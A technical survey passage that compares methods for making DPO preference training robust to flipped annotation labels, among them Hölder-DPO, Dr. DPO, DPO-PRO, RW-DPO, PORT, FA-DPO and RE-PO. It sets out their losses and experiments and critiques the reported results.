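Fujisawa, Adachi and Osborne (2025), in *Scalable Valuation of Human Feedback through Provably Robust Model Alignment*, start from the fact that DPO minimises the Kullback-Leibler divergence, a measure of how far the model's preferences are from those in the data. This divergence penalises the model heavily for giving a recorded label a probability near zero, so a few flips can have a large effect. They replace it with a member of a broader family, the Hölder divergences. Their choice, the density power divergence, compares the data distribution p with the model's distribution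 q through

γ∫q^(1+γ) − (1 + γ)E_p[q^γ].

The first term is an integral over all possible data points, and the second is an average over the data. The number γ controls how quickly improbable labels lose influence. Fujisawa and colleagues approximate the integral by averaging over the recorded labels, which gives each label the loss

γσ(z)^(1+γ) − (1 + γ)σ(z)^γ.

At their default of γ = 2, the loss is 2σ(z)³ − 3σ(z)². Its values at z and −z add up to −1, so it is a symmetric loss, and the two-line proof applies to it. Its optimum is also all or nothing, because of the approximation. A pair has only two possible labels, and summing over both in the first term would put the minimum at the observed probability, 0.74 in the running example, as in DPO. Fujisawa and colleagues describe the approximation as coarse and list it as a limitation.

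The robustness result for Hölder-DPO concerns the influence function, which measures how much the best parameters move when a small share of wrong labels enters the data. A loss is "redescending" if the influence of a flipped label shrinks to zero as the model's preference against that label grows without limit. In this analysis, Hölder-DPO multiplies the DPO gradient by σ(z)^γ, which makes the loss redescending.

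Fujisawa and colleagues present Hölder-DPO as the first alignment loss with this property. DPO, cDPO, rDPO, IPO and Dr. DPO lack it, but the gradients of the sigmoid loss and the in-likelihood correction vanish in the same way. The table shows how much weight each loss gives a label, relative to the weight at a margin of zero. The last column gives the optimum for a pair on which 60% of unflipped labels favour one response.

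| Loss | Relative weight at z = −5 | At z = −3 | At z = 3 | Learned probability for a 60% preference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 1.99 | 1.91 | 0.09 | 0.60 |
| ROPO, α = 14 | 0.27 | 0.40 | 0.17 | 0.88 |
| UDPO, a = 0.8 | 0.03 | 0.20 | 0.16 | 1 |
| Sigmoid | 0.03 | 0.18 | 0.18 | 1 |
| Hölder-DPO, γ = 2 | below 0.01 | 0.03 | 0.03 | 1 |

### Estimating the share of wrong labels

Hölder-DPO also estimates ε, the fraction of labels that are wrong. The estimate relies on the assumption that a model trained on clean data would give every flipped label a probability close to zero. Flipped labels then contribute almost nothing to the divergence, and the remaining data looks like the clean distribution multiplied by 1 − ε. Fujisawa and colleagues multiply the model's probabilities by an extra factor ξ to match this scale, so 1 − ξ estimates ε.

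The formula for the best ξ is the average of σ(z)^γ divided by the average of σ(z)^(1+γ). With the approximated integral, this ratio is always at least 1, which would mean that no labels are wrong. The method therefore multiplies it by the average of σ(z) over all labels. If the model gives correct labels a probability of 1 and flipped labels 0, the ratio is 1 and the average of σ(z) is the share of correct labels. The method uses the product as its estimate of that share and flags the remaining share of labels, starting with the least probable, as wrong.

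An untrained DPO model gives every label a probability of one half, so the estimate starts at zero. It rises as the model becomes more confident, and at the all-or-nothing optimum it equals the share of labels that disagree with the majority on their pair. In the running example, that share is 26%, although the flip rate is 20%. Fujisawa and colleagues say they take the majority opinion as the target and treat departures from it as noise. They consider this reasonable for removing toxic content or following instructions, but potentially harmful in matters of opinion.

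The choice of γ also affects the estimate. The table below shows results from a film-review test with 40% of labels flipped. The last column is calculated from the other two.

| γ | Estimated share of wrong labels | Flagged labels that were flipped | Flipped labels that were flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 25% | 64% | 40% |
| 2 | 24% | 93% | 55% |
| 4 | 31% | 89% | 69% |
| 6 | 41% | 83% | 86% |
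| 8 | 44% | 79% | 86% |

A developer who did not know the true share could not tell which of these estimates to believe. At γ = 2, the estimates were accurate up to 20% flips and too low beyond that. They were nearly perfect on a version of Anthropic's dialogue data in which GPT-4 had rewritten the preferred responses. Such pairs fit the assumption well because the better response is usually obvious.

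On the original Anthropic data, without added flips, the estimate was about 25%. Fujisawa and colleagues print two of the flagged pairs, one about snorting cocaine and one about hiding a camera in someone's belongings. Both responses in each pair engage with the request, and the annotator preferred the less informative one. Fujisawa and colleagues call these labels flipped because the other response is more helpful, but the labels would be correct if the annotator had been asked to prefer the less harmful response. Even so, ordinary DPO trained without the flagged pairs beat Hölder-DPO trained on all of them.

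## Giving each comparison its own weight

Filtering gives a pair a weight of one if it is kept and zero if it is removed. Reweighting also allows values in between, so a doubtful label can keep a little influence. The sigmoid loss and the in-likelihood correction already do this through the shape of a single curve. Other methods calculate an explicit weight for each pair or token, and differ in what they base the weight on.

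### Dr. DPO

Wu, Xie and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Robust Alignment of Language Models*, start from the log-likelihood of each label, which is the DPO loss L(z) with its sign reversed. They let the weights on the training pairs move a limited distance from equality, measured by the Kullback-Leibler divergence, and choose the weights that make the average log-likelihood as high as possible. The result is a loss for a whole batch,

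−β′ log mean[exp(−L(z)/β′)],

where β′ is a new setting, separate from DPO's β. Differentiating this loss multiplies each pair's DPO gradient by

exp(−L(z)/β′) / mean[exp(−L(z)/β′)].

The weight falls as the loss rises. With β′ = 1 and a batch of two pairs whose losses are 0.1 and 3, the exponentials are 0.90 and 0.05, and dividing by their mean gives weights of 1.90 and 0.10. Plain DPO gives the low-loss pair a gradient weight of 0.095 and the high-loss pair 0.95. Dr. DPO changes these to 0.18 and 0.10, so the pair whose label the model contradicts goes from ten times the gradient weight of the other pair to about half.

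A very large β′ reduces the loss to plain DPO, and a very small one concentrates training on the pairs that the model already fits best. A pair's weight also depends on its batch, so a contradicted label gets more weight when the other labels in its batch are contradicted too. With only one pair in the batch, the loss is plain DPO at any β′.

At the recommended setting of β′ = 1, exp(−L(z)) equals σ(z), so the loss is −log of the average σ(z). Over the whole dataset, the model that minimises this loss also minimises the average sigmoid loss, σ(−z). Like the sigmoid loss, Dr. DPO therefore tolerates uniform flips and has an all-or-nothing optimum. By the formula above, the influence of a strongly contradicted label shrinks to zero, although Fujisawa and colleagues list Dr. DPO among the losses in which such a label keeps its influence.

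For β′ above 1, the optimum is finite and equals the margin that DPO would learn times β′/(β′ − 1). At β′ = 2 the margin doubles. In the running example it rises from 1.05 to 2.09, which gives a probability of 0.89, close to the clean 0.9. This match is a coincidence, because the same setting turns a 90% preference into 99% when no labels are flipped.

### A best case with a worst-case name

Distributionally robust optimisation normally protects a model against training data that misrepresents the data it will later be used on. Training minimises the loss under the nearby distribution that makes it highest. *Robust LLM Alignment via Distributionally Robust Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) applies this standard form to DPO. With a Kullback-Leibler limit on how far the distribution can shift, the weights are proportional to exp(+L/β′), or 1.1 and 20 for the two pairs above. This is the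 exact reverse of Dr. DPO's weighting, and a flipped label with a high loss would dominate the batch.

Wu and colleagues define the worst case in the usual way in their background section, but then maximise the log-likelihood instead of the loss, which turns the worst case into a best case. In their example, two labels have log-likelihoods of −0.1 and −1.0, and β′ is 0.1. Nearly all the weight goes to the better-fitting label, and the weighted total improves from −1.1 to −0.2. They call these weights a worst-case distribution, although no other weights with the same sum could give a better total.

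Dr. DPO uses "robust" in a different sense from ordinary distributional robustness, which means tolerable results on any population close to the training data, including one where prompts that are rare in the training data are common. Dr. DPO assumes that the training data is contaminated and that the clean part is the part the model fits easily.

Wu and colleagues also state a theorem that, with enough data, the Dr. DPO loss is an upper bound on the loss under an "ideal" distribution within the permitted distance. This cannot hold for every such distribution. Equal weighting is always within the distance, and it gives the two pairs above an average loss of 1.55, which exceeds their Dr. DPO loss of 0.74. The bound does hold for the favourable weights that the method selects.

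Wu and colleagues trained a 2.8-billion-parameter Pythia model on Anthropic's dialogue data. Without added flips, Dr. DPO ranked 66.2% of held-out pairs correctly, DPO 63.6% and rDPO 64.4%. With 40% flips, the figures were 58.8%, 55.2% and 57.1%. Dr. DPO's lead over DPO was 3.6 points with the added flips, but it was already 2.6 points without them. Wu and colleagues take the lead without added flips as a sign of errors in the original labels, though less overfitting could also explain it.

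The win rates are harder to explain. GPT-4 compared each model's responses with the ones annotators had chosen. When 40% of labels were flipped, DPO's win rate fell from 54.4% to 49.0%, while Dr. DPO's rose from 56.7% to 61.7%. Corrupted labels should not improve a model, and the Dr. DPO model had become worse at ranking responses. It was also slightly closer to its reference than the DPO model was, so moving further from the reference does not explain the gain.

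### DPO-PRO: a worst case for the label only

Kim, Verma and colleagues (2025), in *Lightweight Robust Direct Preference Optimization*, keep the true worst case but limit it to the preference. They argue that developers control how they collect prompts and responses, whereas human judgement stays noisy however much data they gather. Their method, DPO-PRO, needs a soft score q for each pair, meaning an estimate of the probability that the first response is preferred. A share of votes, repeated answers from a language-model judge or a reward model can supply it. An imagined adversary then replaces q with the most damaging p that satisfies

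(p − q)² ≤ ρq(1 − q),

where ρ sets the adversary's freedom. The most damaging choice always moves q against the model's current preference. Unless the move would take p outside the range from 0 to 1, the loss becomes

DPO loss on the soft score + √(ρq(1 − q)) × |z|.

The added term penalizes confidence. It resembles the cDPO penalty of εz, but it applies in both directions and is strongest where the score is close to one half. With ρ = 0.1 and the running example's observed probability of 0.74, the penalty is 0.14 per unit of margin and the optimum is 0.60, which is further from the clean 0.9 than the 0.74 that plain DPO would learn. DPO-PRO limits the damage from trusting a doubtful label but does not correct for flipped labels.

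For scores between 0.35 and 0.65, the same penalty outweighs the evidence and the best margin is exactly zero. The model learns no preference from these close pairs, much as if a filter had removed them. But they remain in training, and their loss pushes the margin back toward zero if the model picks up a preference for them from other pairs.

When a pair has a single yes-or-no label, q is 0 or 1, so the penalty disappears and DPO-PRO reduces to plain DPO. Since most pairs have only one label, the penalty has no effect on much ordinary preference data. Kim and colleagues suggest smoothing the labels first, which gives every pair the same penalty strength. *TPO* (2026) derives a worst case that does affect single labels, by letting the opposite label have a probability of up to ρ. The resulting penalty applies only to positive margins, where the loss matches cDPO with ε = ρ. At negative margins,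 the loss matches DPO.

Kim and colleagues tested DPO-PRO by training Phi-3-mini on UltraFeedback, with soft scores from a reward model. To simulate flips at rate α, they replaced each score q with (1 − α)q + α(1 − q). The table shows how often the reward model scored the trained model's response above the dataset's preferred one.

| Method | No flips | 30% flips | 60% flips |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 29.8% | 28.2% | 21.8% |
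| Dr. DPO | 29.4% | 29.1% | 21.4% |
| DPO-PRO, ρ = 0.008 | 32.6% | 27.8% | 22.0% |
| DPO-PRO, ρ = 0.1 | 27.2% | 27.0% | 24.1% |

Kim and colleagues write that DPO-PRO leads at every noise level on the reward-model measures, but it trails both alternatives when 30% of labels are flipped. With GPT-4o-mini as judge, it led only at 60%. At that rate most labels are wrong and every mixed score lies between 0.4 and 0.6. With ρ = 0.1, these scores fall in the range where the best margin is zero, so the loss is lowest when the model learns nothing. DPO-PRO won there because learning nothing is better than learning reversed preferences.

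In the other test, Llama 3 8B wrote reward functions for allocating calls to mothers in a health programme. Flipping 30% of the preference labels lowered DPO's win rate from 55.0% to 45.0% but raised DPO-PRO's from 35.3% to 63.9%. Such a large gain from worse data suggests the measurements are too noisy to rely on.

### Learning the weights

Weights can in principle restore the clean preference exactly. Qu, Li and Yuan (2026), in *Metadata-Free Meta-Reweighted Direct Preference Optimization under Noisy Preference Labels*, give a weight g₊ to labels that favour the first response and g₋ to labels that favour the second. The best margin is then

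z = log[p̃/(1 − p̃)] + log(g₊/g₋).

In the running example, the observed probability of 0.74 has log-odds of 1.05, and the clean probability of 0.9 has log-odds of 2.20. The weights have to make up the difference of 1.15, so labels for the better response need 3.2 times the weight of labels for the worse one.

Finding such weights takes two nested optimisations. The inner one trains the language model with the current weights, and the outer one adjusts the weights so that the trained model performs well on a separate set of clean labels. Qu and colleagues prove that the best weights recover the clean preference under ideal conditions, which include knowing the clean preference probability for every pair in the outer problem. Developers don't have these probabilities. The theorem shows that weights can express the correction, but not that noisy data is enough to find them.

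The practical method, PACMR-DPO, replaces the clean labels with a consistency test. It translates each prompt into Chinese and back into English, leaves the two responses unchanged, and checks whether the model still prefers the same one. The test counts only pairs on which the model is at least 60% confident. A small network computes each training pair's weight from the margin and the sum of the two implicit rewards. To update this network, the method shifts the language model's parameters slightly in each direction along the outer gradient and measures how each pair's loss changes. This shows whether training on that pair would improve consistency, without the extra computation of differentiating through the training step.

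Consistency is weak evidence of correctness, because a model that always scores the longer response higher will usually do so under a reworded prompt as well. The outer loss also falls whenever the model becomes more confident in a choice it already makes, so minimizing it can favor weights that reinforce existing mistakes.

Qu and colleagues trained Llama-2-7B for one epoch with 20%, 30% or 40% of labels flipped. GPT-5.1 then compared each method's responses with those of a DPO model on 800 prompts. Ties do not count as wins in the table.

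| Method | Summaries 20% | 30% | 40% | Dialogue 20% | 30% | 40% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| rDPO | 45.4% | 53.6% | 52.4% | 44.5% | 49.9% | 41.4% |
| Dr. DPO | 55.4% | 60.9% | 49.6% | 60.5% | 60.6% | 39.9% |
| Fixed weight σ(z) | 55.0% | 61.5% | 49.4% | 62.6% | 63.9% | 37.5% |
| PACMR-DPO | 61.6% | 61.1% | 61.1% | 65.1% | 74.0% | 40.6% |

The fixed weight σ(z) is Dr. DPO's weight at β′ = 1 without the division by the batch mean, and the two methods perform almost the same. Learned weights were clearly better in about half of the conditions, but part of that advantage depends on the confidence threshold. On summaries with 20% of the labels flipped, thresholds of 55% and 70% gave win rates of 54.6% and 50.9%, both below Dr. DPO's.

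The learned weights show how well PACMR-DPO recognised flipped labels. On summaries with 20% of labels flipped, unflipped labels had an average weight of 0.72 and flipped labels 0.33. On dialogue with 40% flipped, the averages were nearly equal, at 0.52 and 0.50. In that dialogue setting, PACMR-DPO still beat DPO in 41% of comparisons and lost only 17%, so its advantage there is very unlikely to come from recognising flipped labels.

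Using clean labels in the outer problem gave similar results overall, sometimes better and sometimes worse. Qu and colleagues caution that a small clean set may not represent the full range of preferences, so the comparison does not rule out a benefit from clean labels.

### RW-DPO: a reliability for each label

Luo and colleagues give each label a reliability w and set the probability of the recorded label to

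wσ(z) + (1 − w)σ(−z).

This is the in-likelihood correction with a separate flip rate, 1 − w, for each pair. At w = 1 the pair trains as in DPO, at 0.5 it has no effect, and at 0 it trains the model towards the opposite label. The effect of the reliability w on the gradient depends on the margin. Lowering w from 1 to 0.6 cuts the gradient weight from 0.50 to 0.10 at a margin of zero, and from 0.95 to 0.02 at a margin of −3.

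Without a constraint on w, the method would set it to zero for every label that contradicts the model. RW-DPO therefore adds a penalty for lowering w. Labels that match the model's ranking, or contradict it only mildly, keep a reliability w of exactly 1. Stronger contradictions lower w, and because the penalty levels off, a sufficiently strong one can reverse the label. The procedure starts with an ordinary DPO fit, then alternates between updating the reliabilities and training the model. Because margins grow during training, a fixed threshold on the raw margins would flag more and more labels, so the method first divides them by a measure of their spread.

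Luo and colleagues also tested RW-DPO in the simulations that compared rDPO with the in-likelihood correction. The simulations included random flips, flips confined to clear-cut pairs, and feature-dependent flips, which follow a feature unrelated to the true preference. The table gives the average angle, in degrees, between the estimated and true preference directions. "Trimming" is a filter that drops suspicious comparisons.

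| Method | Random | Feature-dependent | Clear-cut |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct labels | 8.6 | 8.8 | 4.5 |
| DPO | 21.9 | 33.9 | 8.6 |
| rDPO | 21.9 | 33.9 | 8.4 |
| In-likelihood | 21.4 | 32.7 | 5.3 |
| Trimming | 21.9 | 33.0 | 5.4 |
| RW-DPO | 21.7 | 32.4 | 5.3 |

Under random flips, plain DPO's estimate still points in the right direction on average if the features are symmetrically distributed. RW-DPO, like rDPO, mainly corrects the estimate's length. With clean labels, RW-DPO's relative error was 0.178, only slightly above DPO's 0.162, while rDPO's was 0.445 when its assumed flip rate was positive.

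Feature-dependent flips turn DPO towards a wrong direction, and every method stays more than 32 degrees away from the truth. To see why, suppose an extreme case in which annotators judge by quality except when quality and length disagree, and then choose the longer response. Length now explains every label, so no label looks suspicious. Luo and colleagues show that RW-DPO stays near the wrong direction if DPO starts it there. It doesn't take many flips to cause this problem, because for features spread evenly over a ball, two directions 30 degrees apart disagree on only one pair in six.

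RW-DPO flagged 95% of the flipped labels and fewer than 1% of the unflipped ones when the flips were clear-cut. Trimming flagged 94% and did almost as well on the angle, so using weights between zero and one added little where the errors were obvious.

Any method is limited in how accurately it can detect flipped labels on close pairs. Luo and colleagues prove that, with one label per pair and even odds of a flip, someone who knew the true preferences exactly would still misjudge whether a label was flipped 10% of the time on a pair with P* = 0.9, and 40% of the time on a pair with P* = 0.6. Identifying every flip among 20,000 labels would require a true margin of about log 20,000, or 9.9, on every pair, which corresponds to a clean probability of roughly 99.995%.

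They also trained a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model on 19,852 UltraFeedback pairs. They used a reward model to compare this model's responses with those of a DPO model trained without added flips. The comparison included *PLC-DPO*, which uses the margin to estimate whether each label is correct, flipped or a tie, and mixes the corresponding losses.

| Method | No added flips | 10% flips | 20% flips | 30% flips |
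|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 50.0% | 45.9% | 41.7% | 34.5% |
| rDPO, true flip rate | n/a | 49.4% | 46.6% | 40.0% |
| PLC-DPO | 53.8% | 53.7% | 54.2% | 54.0% |
| RW-DPO | 52.8% | 53.4% | 53.7% | 55.1% |

Training with RW-DPO or PLC-DPO on data that included flipped labels produced better responses than training with DPO on data without them. But neither method identified most of the flips. RW-DPO flagged about 30% of flipped labels and 11 to 13% of the rest, so at most half of the labels it flagged were actually flipped. PLC-DPO corrected flipped labels no more often than chance, yet its win rates were as good as RW-DPO's. Plain smoothing does not explain the improvement either. PLC-DPO put about 11% of its weight on reversed labels, but when cDPO put 10% there in the test with 10% flips, it did worse than DPO.

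### PORT: weights for tokens

A response can be worse overall and still contain good sentences, so *PORT* (Zhu, Wei and colleagues, 2026) weights tokens instead of whole pairs. The DPO margin is a sum over token positions, and PORT multiplies each position's contribution by its own weight before summing.

To find the weights, PORT pools the probabilities of all tokens in the batch and ranks them from 0 to 1. At each position it subtracts the rank of the preferred response's token from that of the rejected response's token. A large positive gap means that the model finds the rejected token much more natural, which Zhu and colleagues treat as a sign of a wrong label. The weight is

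1.5 × exp(−0.3 × gap).

The caption of their overview figure prints the exponent with the opposite sign, which would favour suspect tokens.

Since the gap lies between −1 and 1, the weights run only from 1.1 to 2.0, so PORT never comes close to removing a token. Because every weight is above 1, the weighting also acts like a higher β, which may account for some of PORT's effect. The pair as a whole still gets DPO's gradient weight, which is nearly 1 when the model strongly contradicts the label.

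The comparison by position is also crude. In an example from Zhu and colleagues, one response names Canberra as Australia's capital and explains why it was built, while the other names Sydney because it is the largest city. After the city names, the tokens at matching positions are mostly unrelated. The gap is a proxy for the size of a token's gradient multiplied by the flip rate, a quantity in their theory. Its correlation with that quantity was 0.45 across 8,752 tokens, so the gap accounts for about a fifth of its variation.

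With 30% of labels flipped in AlpacaFarm, a set of instructions and responses, PORT raised Llama-2-7B's win rate to 67.6%, compared with 56.8% for DPO and 61.6% for Dr. DPO. On the newer Qwen3-4B, PORT's lead over Dr. DPO was 1.1 points, less than the variation between training runs.

### Hard pairs and wrong labels

All these methods except DPO-PRO and TPO rely on the model's own predictions to decide which labels should get less weight. A flipped label tends to have a high loss, but so does a correct label on a pair that is difficult, unusual or not yet learned.

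Suppose annotators chose the more detailed response in 95% of pairs and a short one in the other 5%. Partway through training, the model has learned to score detailed responses higher, so its margin is 2 on the common pairs and −2 on the rare ones. The table shows the rare pairs' share of the total gradient weight.

| Weighting | Share for the 5% |
|---|---|
| Ordinary worst case, β′ = 1 | 74% |
| DPO | 28% |
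| Dr. DPO, β′ = 2 | 13% |
| Dr. DPO, β′ = 1 | 5% |
| Dr. DPO, β′ = 0.5 | 0.7% |
| Removal | 0% |

The lower rows are better if the 5% are flipped labels, but if they are correct labels from people who asked for brevity, the lower rows keep the model from learning what those people want. The losses are identical in both cases, so no function of the loss can determine which row is better.

How often suspicion is justified depends on how good the model is. If a model ranks a share A of pairs correctly and uniform flips strike at rate ε, independently of the model's mistakes, the share of contradicted labels that are really flipped is

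Aε/[Aε + (1 − A)(1 − ε)].

When 20% of labels are flipped, flips make up 32% of the labels contradicted by a model that ranks 65% of pairs correctly, 50% at 80% accuracy and 83% at 95%. They are the majority only if the model makes fewer errors than the annotators. Preference models often rank well under 80% of held-out pairs correctly, which is consistent with the poor precision of RW-DPO's flags on a real language model.

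Early training is the riskiest time to reweight. Zhu and colleagues show that a small amount of their reweighting is sure to reduce the bias from uniform flips if the flip rate exceeds the model's average value of σ(−z) on clean labels. At the start every margin is zero and this average is one half, so the condition fails at any flip rate below that, and reducing a pair's weight loses more correct signal than noise. PORT nevertheless applies its weights from the beginning. Waiting too long is also risky, because once a model has memorised the flipped labels, its predictions no longer contradict them. In the tests by Luo and colleagues, a second epoch still raised the precision of the flags from 17–42% to 24–50%.

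Liu, Yang and colleagues (2026) try to treat the two kinds of high-loss pair differently in *CompassDPO*, first released as wDPO. When a label opposes the direction in which the model is learning, the method softens the loss by mixing, but only after a warm-up period and for a limited number of pairs. For the most extreme losses, it pulls each pair's contribution towards a limit without removing it, so that hard examples still have some effect. They report better results than DPO on safety data with four base models, especially with added label flips. The warm-up and the limits reduce the harm from mistakes, but both treatments rely on the same margin, which does not show whether a surprising label is wrong.

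*Keep the Best, Forget the Rest* introduces RAPPO, which drops the hardest and most ambiguous pairs from the DPO loss, and reports 34.8% higher helpfulness than DPO on a safety dataset. This gain does not show that the dropped labels were wrong, because correctly labeled pairs whose responses are close in quality also carry little information and may be hard to learn from.

PORT's caution can also slow learning from correct labels. Zhu and colleagues split 128 dialogue pairs by how clearly the untrained model separated the two responses. Under DPO, the loss fell at nearly the same speed in both halves, but under PORT it fell much more slowly for the poorly separated pairs. An independent reward model agreed with the labels on 82.8% of the well-separated pairs and 59.4% of the others. By that measure, most of the labels that the model learned slowly under PORT were correct.

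Most of these experiments flip labels at random, which favours reweighting because many of the flips land on easy pairs, where they stand out. Zhu and colleagues also tried flips that were more common on close pairs, at the same 40% noise level on Anthropic's dialogue data. With these flips, Dr. DPO's lead over DPO in win rate shrank from 8.4 points to 5.0, and PORT's shrank from 12.5 to 9.0.

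## Flip rates that vary with the pair or the annotator

Annotation errors are more common in some parts of a dataset than in others. People tire on long or complex responses and miss mistakes in subjects they do not know. *Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference* (2026) attributes inconsistent scores to fatigue and differing standards, and adds that language-model judges often favour wordy answers that are factually wrong. It calls learning from such data an open challenge.

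Pairs of similar responses need separate treatment. Sun and colleagues use an idea from psychology to simulate annotators who mislabel such pairs more often, but their formula amounts to Bradley-Terry randomness, which the standard loss already handles. A flip rate therefore has to cover only the remaining errors, such as careless clicks that become more common as the responses get harder to tell apart.

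### What an average rate gets wrong

Suppose two pairs both have a clean probability of 0.9. One is short and easy, with a flip rate of 0.05, and the other is long and specialised, with a flip rate of 0.35. Their observed probabilities are 0.86 and 0.62. An rDPO correction at the average flip rate of 0.2 turns 0.86 into 1.1, so the first pair's margin grows without limit, and turns 0.62 into only 0.70. Correcting each pair at its own flip rate would bring both back to 0.9.

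If the two rates belong to two annotators who receive pairs at random, using the average rate causes no such distortion, but it wastes information. One label from the careful annotator is worth nine from the careless one, by the factor 1/(1 − 2ε)² in the rDPO guarantee, yet a single rate gives their labels the same weight.

### FA-DPO: predicting flips from the pair

Xu and colleagues call their method Flipping-Aware DPO, or FA-DPO. It builds on their two-stage account of annotation, a choice that reflects the annotator's true intention and then a possible flip. The loss is the in-likelihood correction with a separate flip rate for each pair:

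−log[(1 − ε_x)σ(z) + ε_xσ(−z)].

At a margin z of zero, the gradient weight is ½ − ε_x, which is 0.45 for the easy pair above and 0.15 for the hard one. The weight is negative when the flip rate ε_x is above one half.

A logistic regression predicts ε_x from six features of the pair: the average and the absolute difference, over the two responses, of the length, the log-probability under the model and the implicit reward. Swapping the two responses leaves all six unchanged. Xu and colleagues describe the log-probability features as perplexity, a measure of how unpredictable text is. But perplexity normally divides by length and their formula does not, so these features partly measure length again.

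The method alternates between estimating the flip model and the language model. With the language model fixed, raising ε_x lowers the loss on every label that the language model contradicts and increases the loss on every label that it supports. The regression has only seven parameters, so it can't raise the flip rate for one label alone, only for a whole kind of pair, such as long ones, when the language model contradicts many of their labels.

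This is also why training begins with ordinary DPO. Before any training, every margin is zero and the expression in brackets is one half for any ε_x, so the flip model gets no training signal. In a test with 20% flips and the same schedule of alternating updates, the final model ranked 98.4% of pairs correctly with this warm-up and 77.0% without it. The warm-up adds little computation, because all methods train for one epoch and the features come from calculations that DPO already makes.

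Xu and colleagues prove two theorems about the method:

- **Consistency.** With unlimited data, the FA-DPO loss on flipped labels has the same minimiser as the DPO loss on clean ones. This requires the correct ε_x for every pair, and no ε_x may equal one half.
- **Convergence of the flip model.** Gradient descent finds the correct flip model quickly if the language model already gives the true preference probabilities. The features must also vary independently, and the proof needs every true preference to stay some distance from an even split.

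The first theorem assumes that the flip model is right, and the second assumes that the language model is right. Neither shows that alternately updating the two models will lead to the correct pair when both start out wrong. The correct pair cannot be identified from the labels alone, because a clean probability P* with a flip rate ε_x produces the same observed probability as 1 − P* with a flip rate of 1 − ε_x. The warm-up favours whichever of these solutions agrees with most of the labels.

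### Tests with flips that follow a rule

To simulate pair-dependent flips, Xu and colleagues drew a random logistic model on the same kinds of features, scored every training pair with it and flipped the pairs that scored above 0.8. They adjusted the model to flip 10, 20, 30 or 40% of the pairs. They deliberately made FA-DPO's flip model imperfect by letting it use only the length features to predict these flips.

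The table shows the percentage of clean test pairs that Pythia-1B, a small language model, ranked correctly after training on HH_Golden. HH_Golden is a version of Anthropic's dialogue data in which the preferred and rejected responses differ widely.

| Method | No flips | 10% | 20% | 30% | 40% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 98.9 | 93.5 | 83.5 | 73.3 | 58.6 |
| cDPO | 99.2 | 93.2 | 82.5 | 73.3 | 60.9 |
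| rDPO | 96.8 | 96.7 | 87.8 | 73.7 | 56.8 |
| FA-DPO | 99.6 | 99.2 | 98.1 | 99.0 | 98.8 |

DPO loses about one point of accuracy for each percentage point of flips, which is roughly what would happen if it learned the reversed preference on the kinds of pair that the rule flipped and the right preference on the rest. Uniform flips would not teach it a reversed preference for any kind of pair. cDPO and rDPO do little better than DPO at the higher rates because they assume a single flip rate, and these errors are almost certain in one part of the data and absent elsewhere.

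FA-DPO recovers because true preferences follow the same pattern in both parts of HH_Golden. The language model learns this pattern from the unflipped majority, and the flip model reverses the labels on pairs of certain lengths, where they contradict it. It would also reverse accurate labels if people wanted something different from responses of those lengths. The experimenters also built the flips from the features that FA-DPO uses, which gives it an advantage, just as uniform flips favour rDPO.

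The results hold for larger models. With 40% of UltraFeedback preferences flipped, Llama-3.1-8B ranked 78.9% of test pairs correctly when trained with FA-DPO and 65.0% with DPO. Its win rate against the model before preference training, as judged by GPT-4o, was 68.5% with FA-DPO and 56.1% with DPO. Win rates for the small model were less regular. DPO's rose from 56.4% to 64.4% as flips on UltraFeedback increased from 20% to 40%, although its accuracy fell.

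Only the runs without added flips test whether FA-DPO can find real annotation errors. Xu and colleagues used all six features in these runs. On UltraFeedback, Pythia-1B's accuracy rose from 68.2% with DPO to 73.1% with FA-DPO, but its win rate barely changed, from 67.0% to 66.9%. The accuracy test excluded pairs with nearly equal scores, so the gain was measured only on clear preferences.

### RE-PO: a reliability for each annotator

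*RE-PO* assigns a flip rate to each annotator instead of each pair. An early version, in *Robust Preference Optimization* (Cao, Xu and colleagues, 2025), assumes that every label is a noisy observation of a hidden "collective preference". Annotator k's reliability, η_k, is the probability that their label matches this preference, so their flip rate is 1 − η_k.

The method fits the model and the reliabilities with expectation-maximisation, a standard procedure for data with a hidden part. Here the hidden part is whether each label is correct. Dawid and Skene used the procedure in 1979 to estimate observers' error rates, and Chen and colleagues extended the idea to crowdsourced comparisons in 2013. Each round has two steps:

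1. **Estimate.** The probability that the label is correct is the posterior from the in-likelihood correction, with the annotator's own flip rate: w = η_kσ(z)/[η_kσ(z) + (1 − η_k)σ(−z)].
2. **Update.** The model trains on w × (−log σ(z)) + (1 − w) × (−log σ(−z)), which is cDPO with its own smoothing of 1 − w for each label. The annotator's new reliability is the average w over their labels.

Suppose the model gives the labelled winner a probability of 0.3. If the annotator's reliability is 0.9, w is 0.79, and the update moves the model's probability well above 0.5. If the reliability is 0.65, w is 0.44, so the model moves towards the label but still favours the other response.

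In practice, the method recomputes w for every batch and moves each reliability a tenth of the way towards the batch average. The model's gradient then equals that of the in-likelihood correction at the current reliabilities. RE-PO adds a way to learn the flip rates during training.

Cao and colleagues prove that the estimated reliability converges to the true one from any starting value between 0 and 1. The proof assumes that the model's probabilities equal the true preference probabilities, that these are not all one half, and that each update uses the whole dataset. If every margin is zero, w equals η_k for every label and the reliability never changes. If the model has memorised the labels, every w is close to 1 and every annotator looks reliable.

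To check the theorem, they trained a 0.5-billion-parameter Qwen model on copies of UltraFeedback with different amounts of added noise, treating each copy as a separate annotator. The estimated reliabilities closely followed those calculated from GPT-4o's labels. When only one of two simulated annotators became noisier, the estimate for the other stayed stable.

### RE-PO with other losses

Cao and colleagues apply the method to other preference losses by converting each loss into a probability. They subtract the loss for the recorded label from the loss for the opposite label, then take the sigmoid of the difference. For DPO, the difference is z, which gives the Bradley-Terry probability σ(z).

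The conversion works less well for IPO. With the loss (z − ½)², the difference is 2z and the probability is σ(2z). For a fully trusted label, the printed update then minimises −log σ(2z), which is a DPO loss with twice the margin and lacks IPO's finite target. Doubling the IPO loss would change the implied probability to σ(4z) without changing the model that minimises the loss. The later version in *RE-PO* limits the claim of exact equivalence to "likelihood-style losses" such as DPO.

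The main experiments also cover SimPO, which drops the reference model and averages log-probabilities over a response's length, and CPO, which adds a term to raise the preferred response's probability. The table gives win rates on AlpacaEval 2, where a language model judges responses against reference answers. A statistical adjustment corrects for the judge's bias toward longer responses.

| Loss | Mistral-7B, standard | Mistral-7B, RE-PO | Llama-3-8B, standard | Llama-3-8B, RE-PO |
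|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 28.5% | 35.5% | 40.8% | 44.1% |
| IPO | 30.8% | 32.9% | 43.6% | 48.3% |
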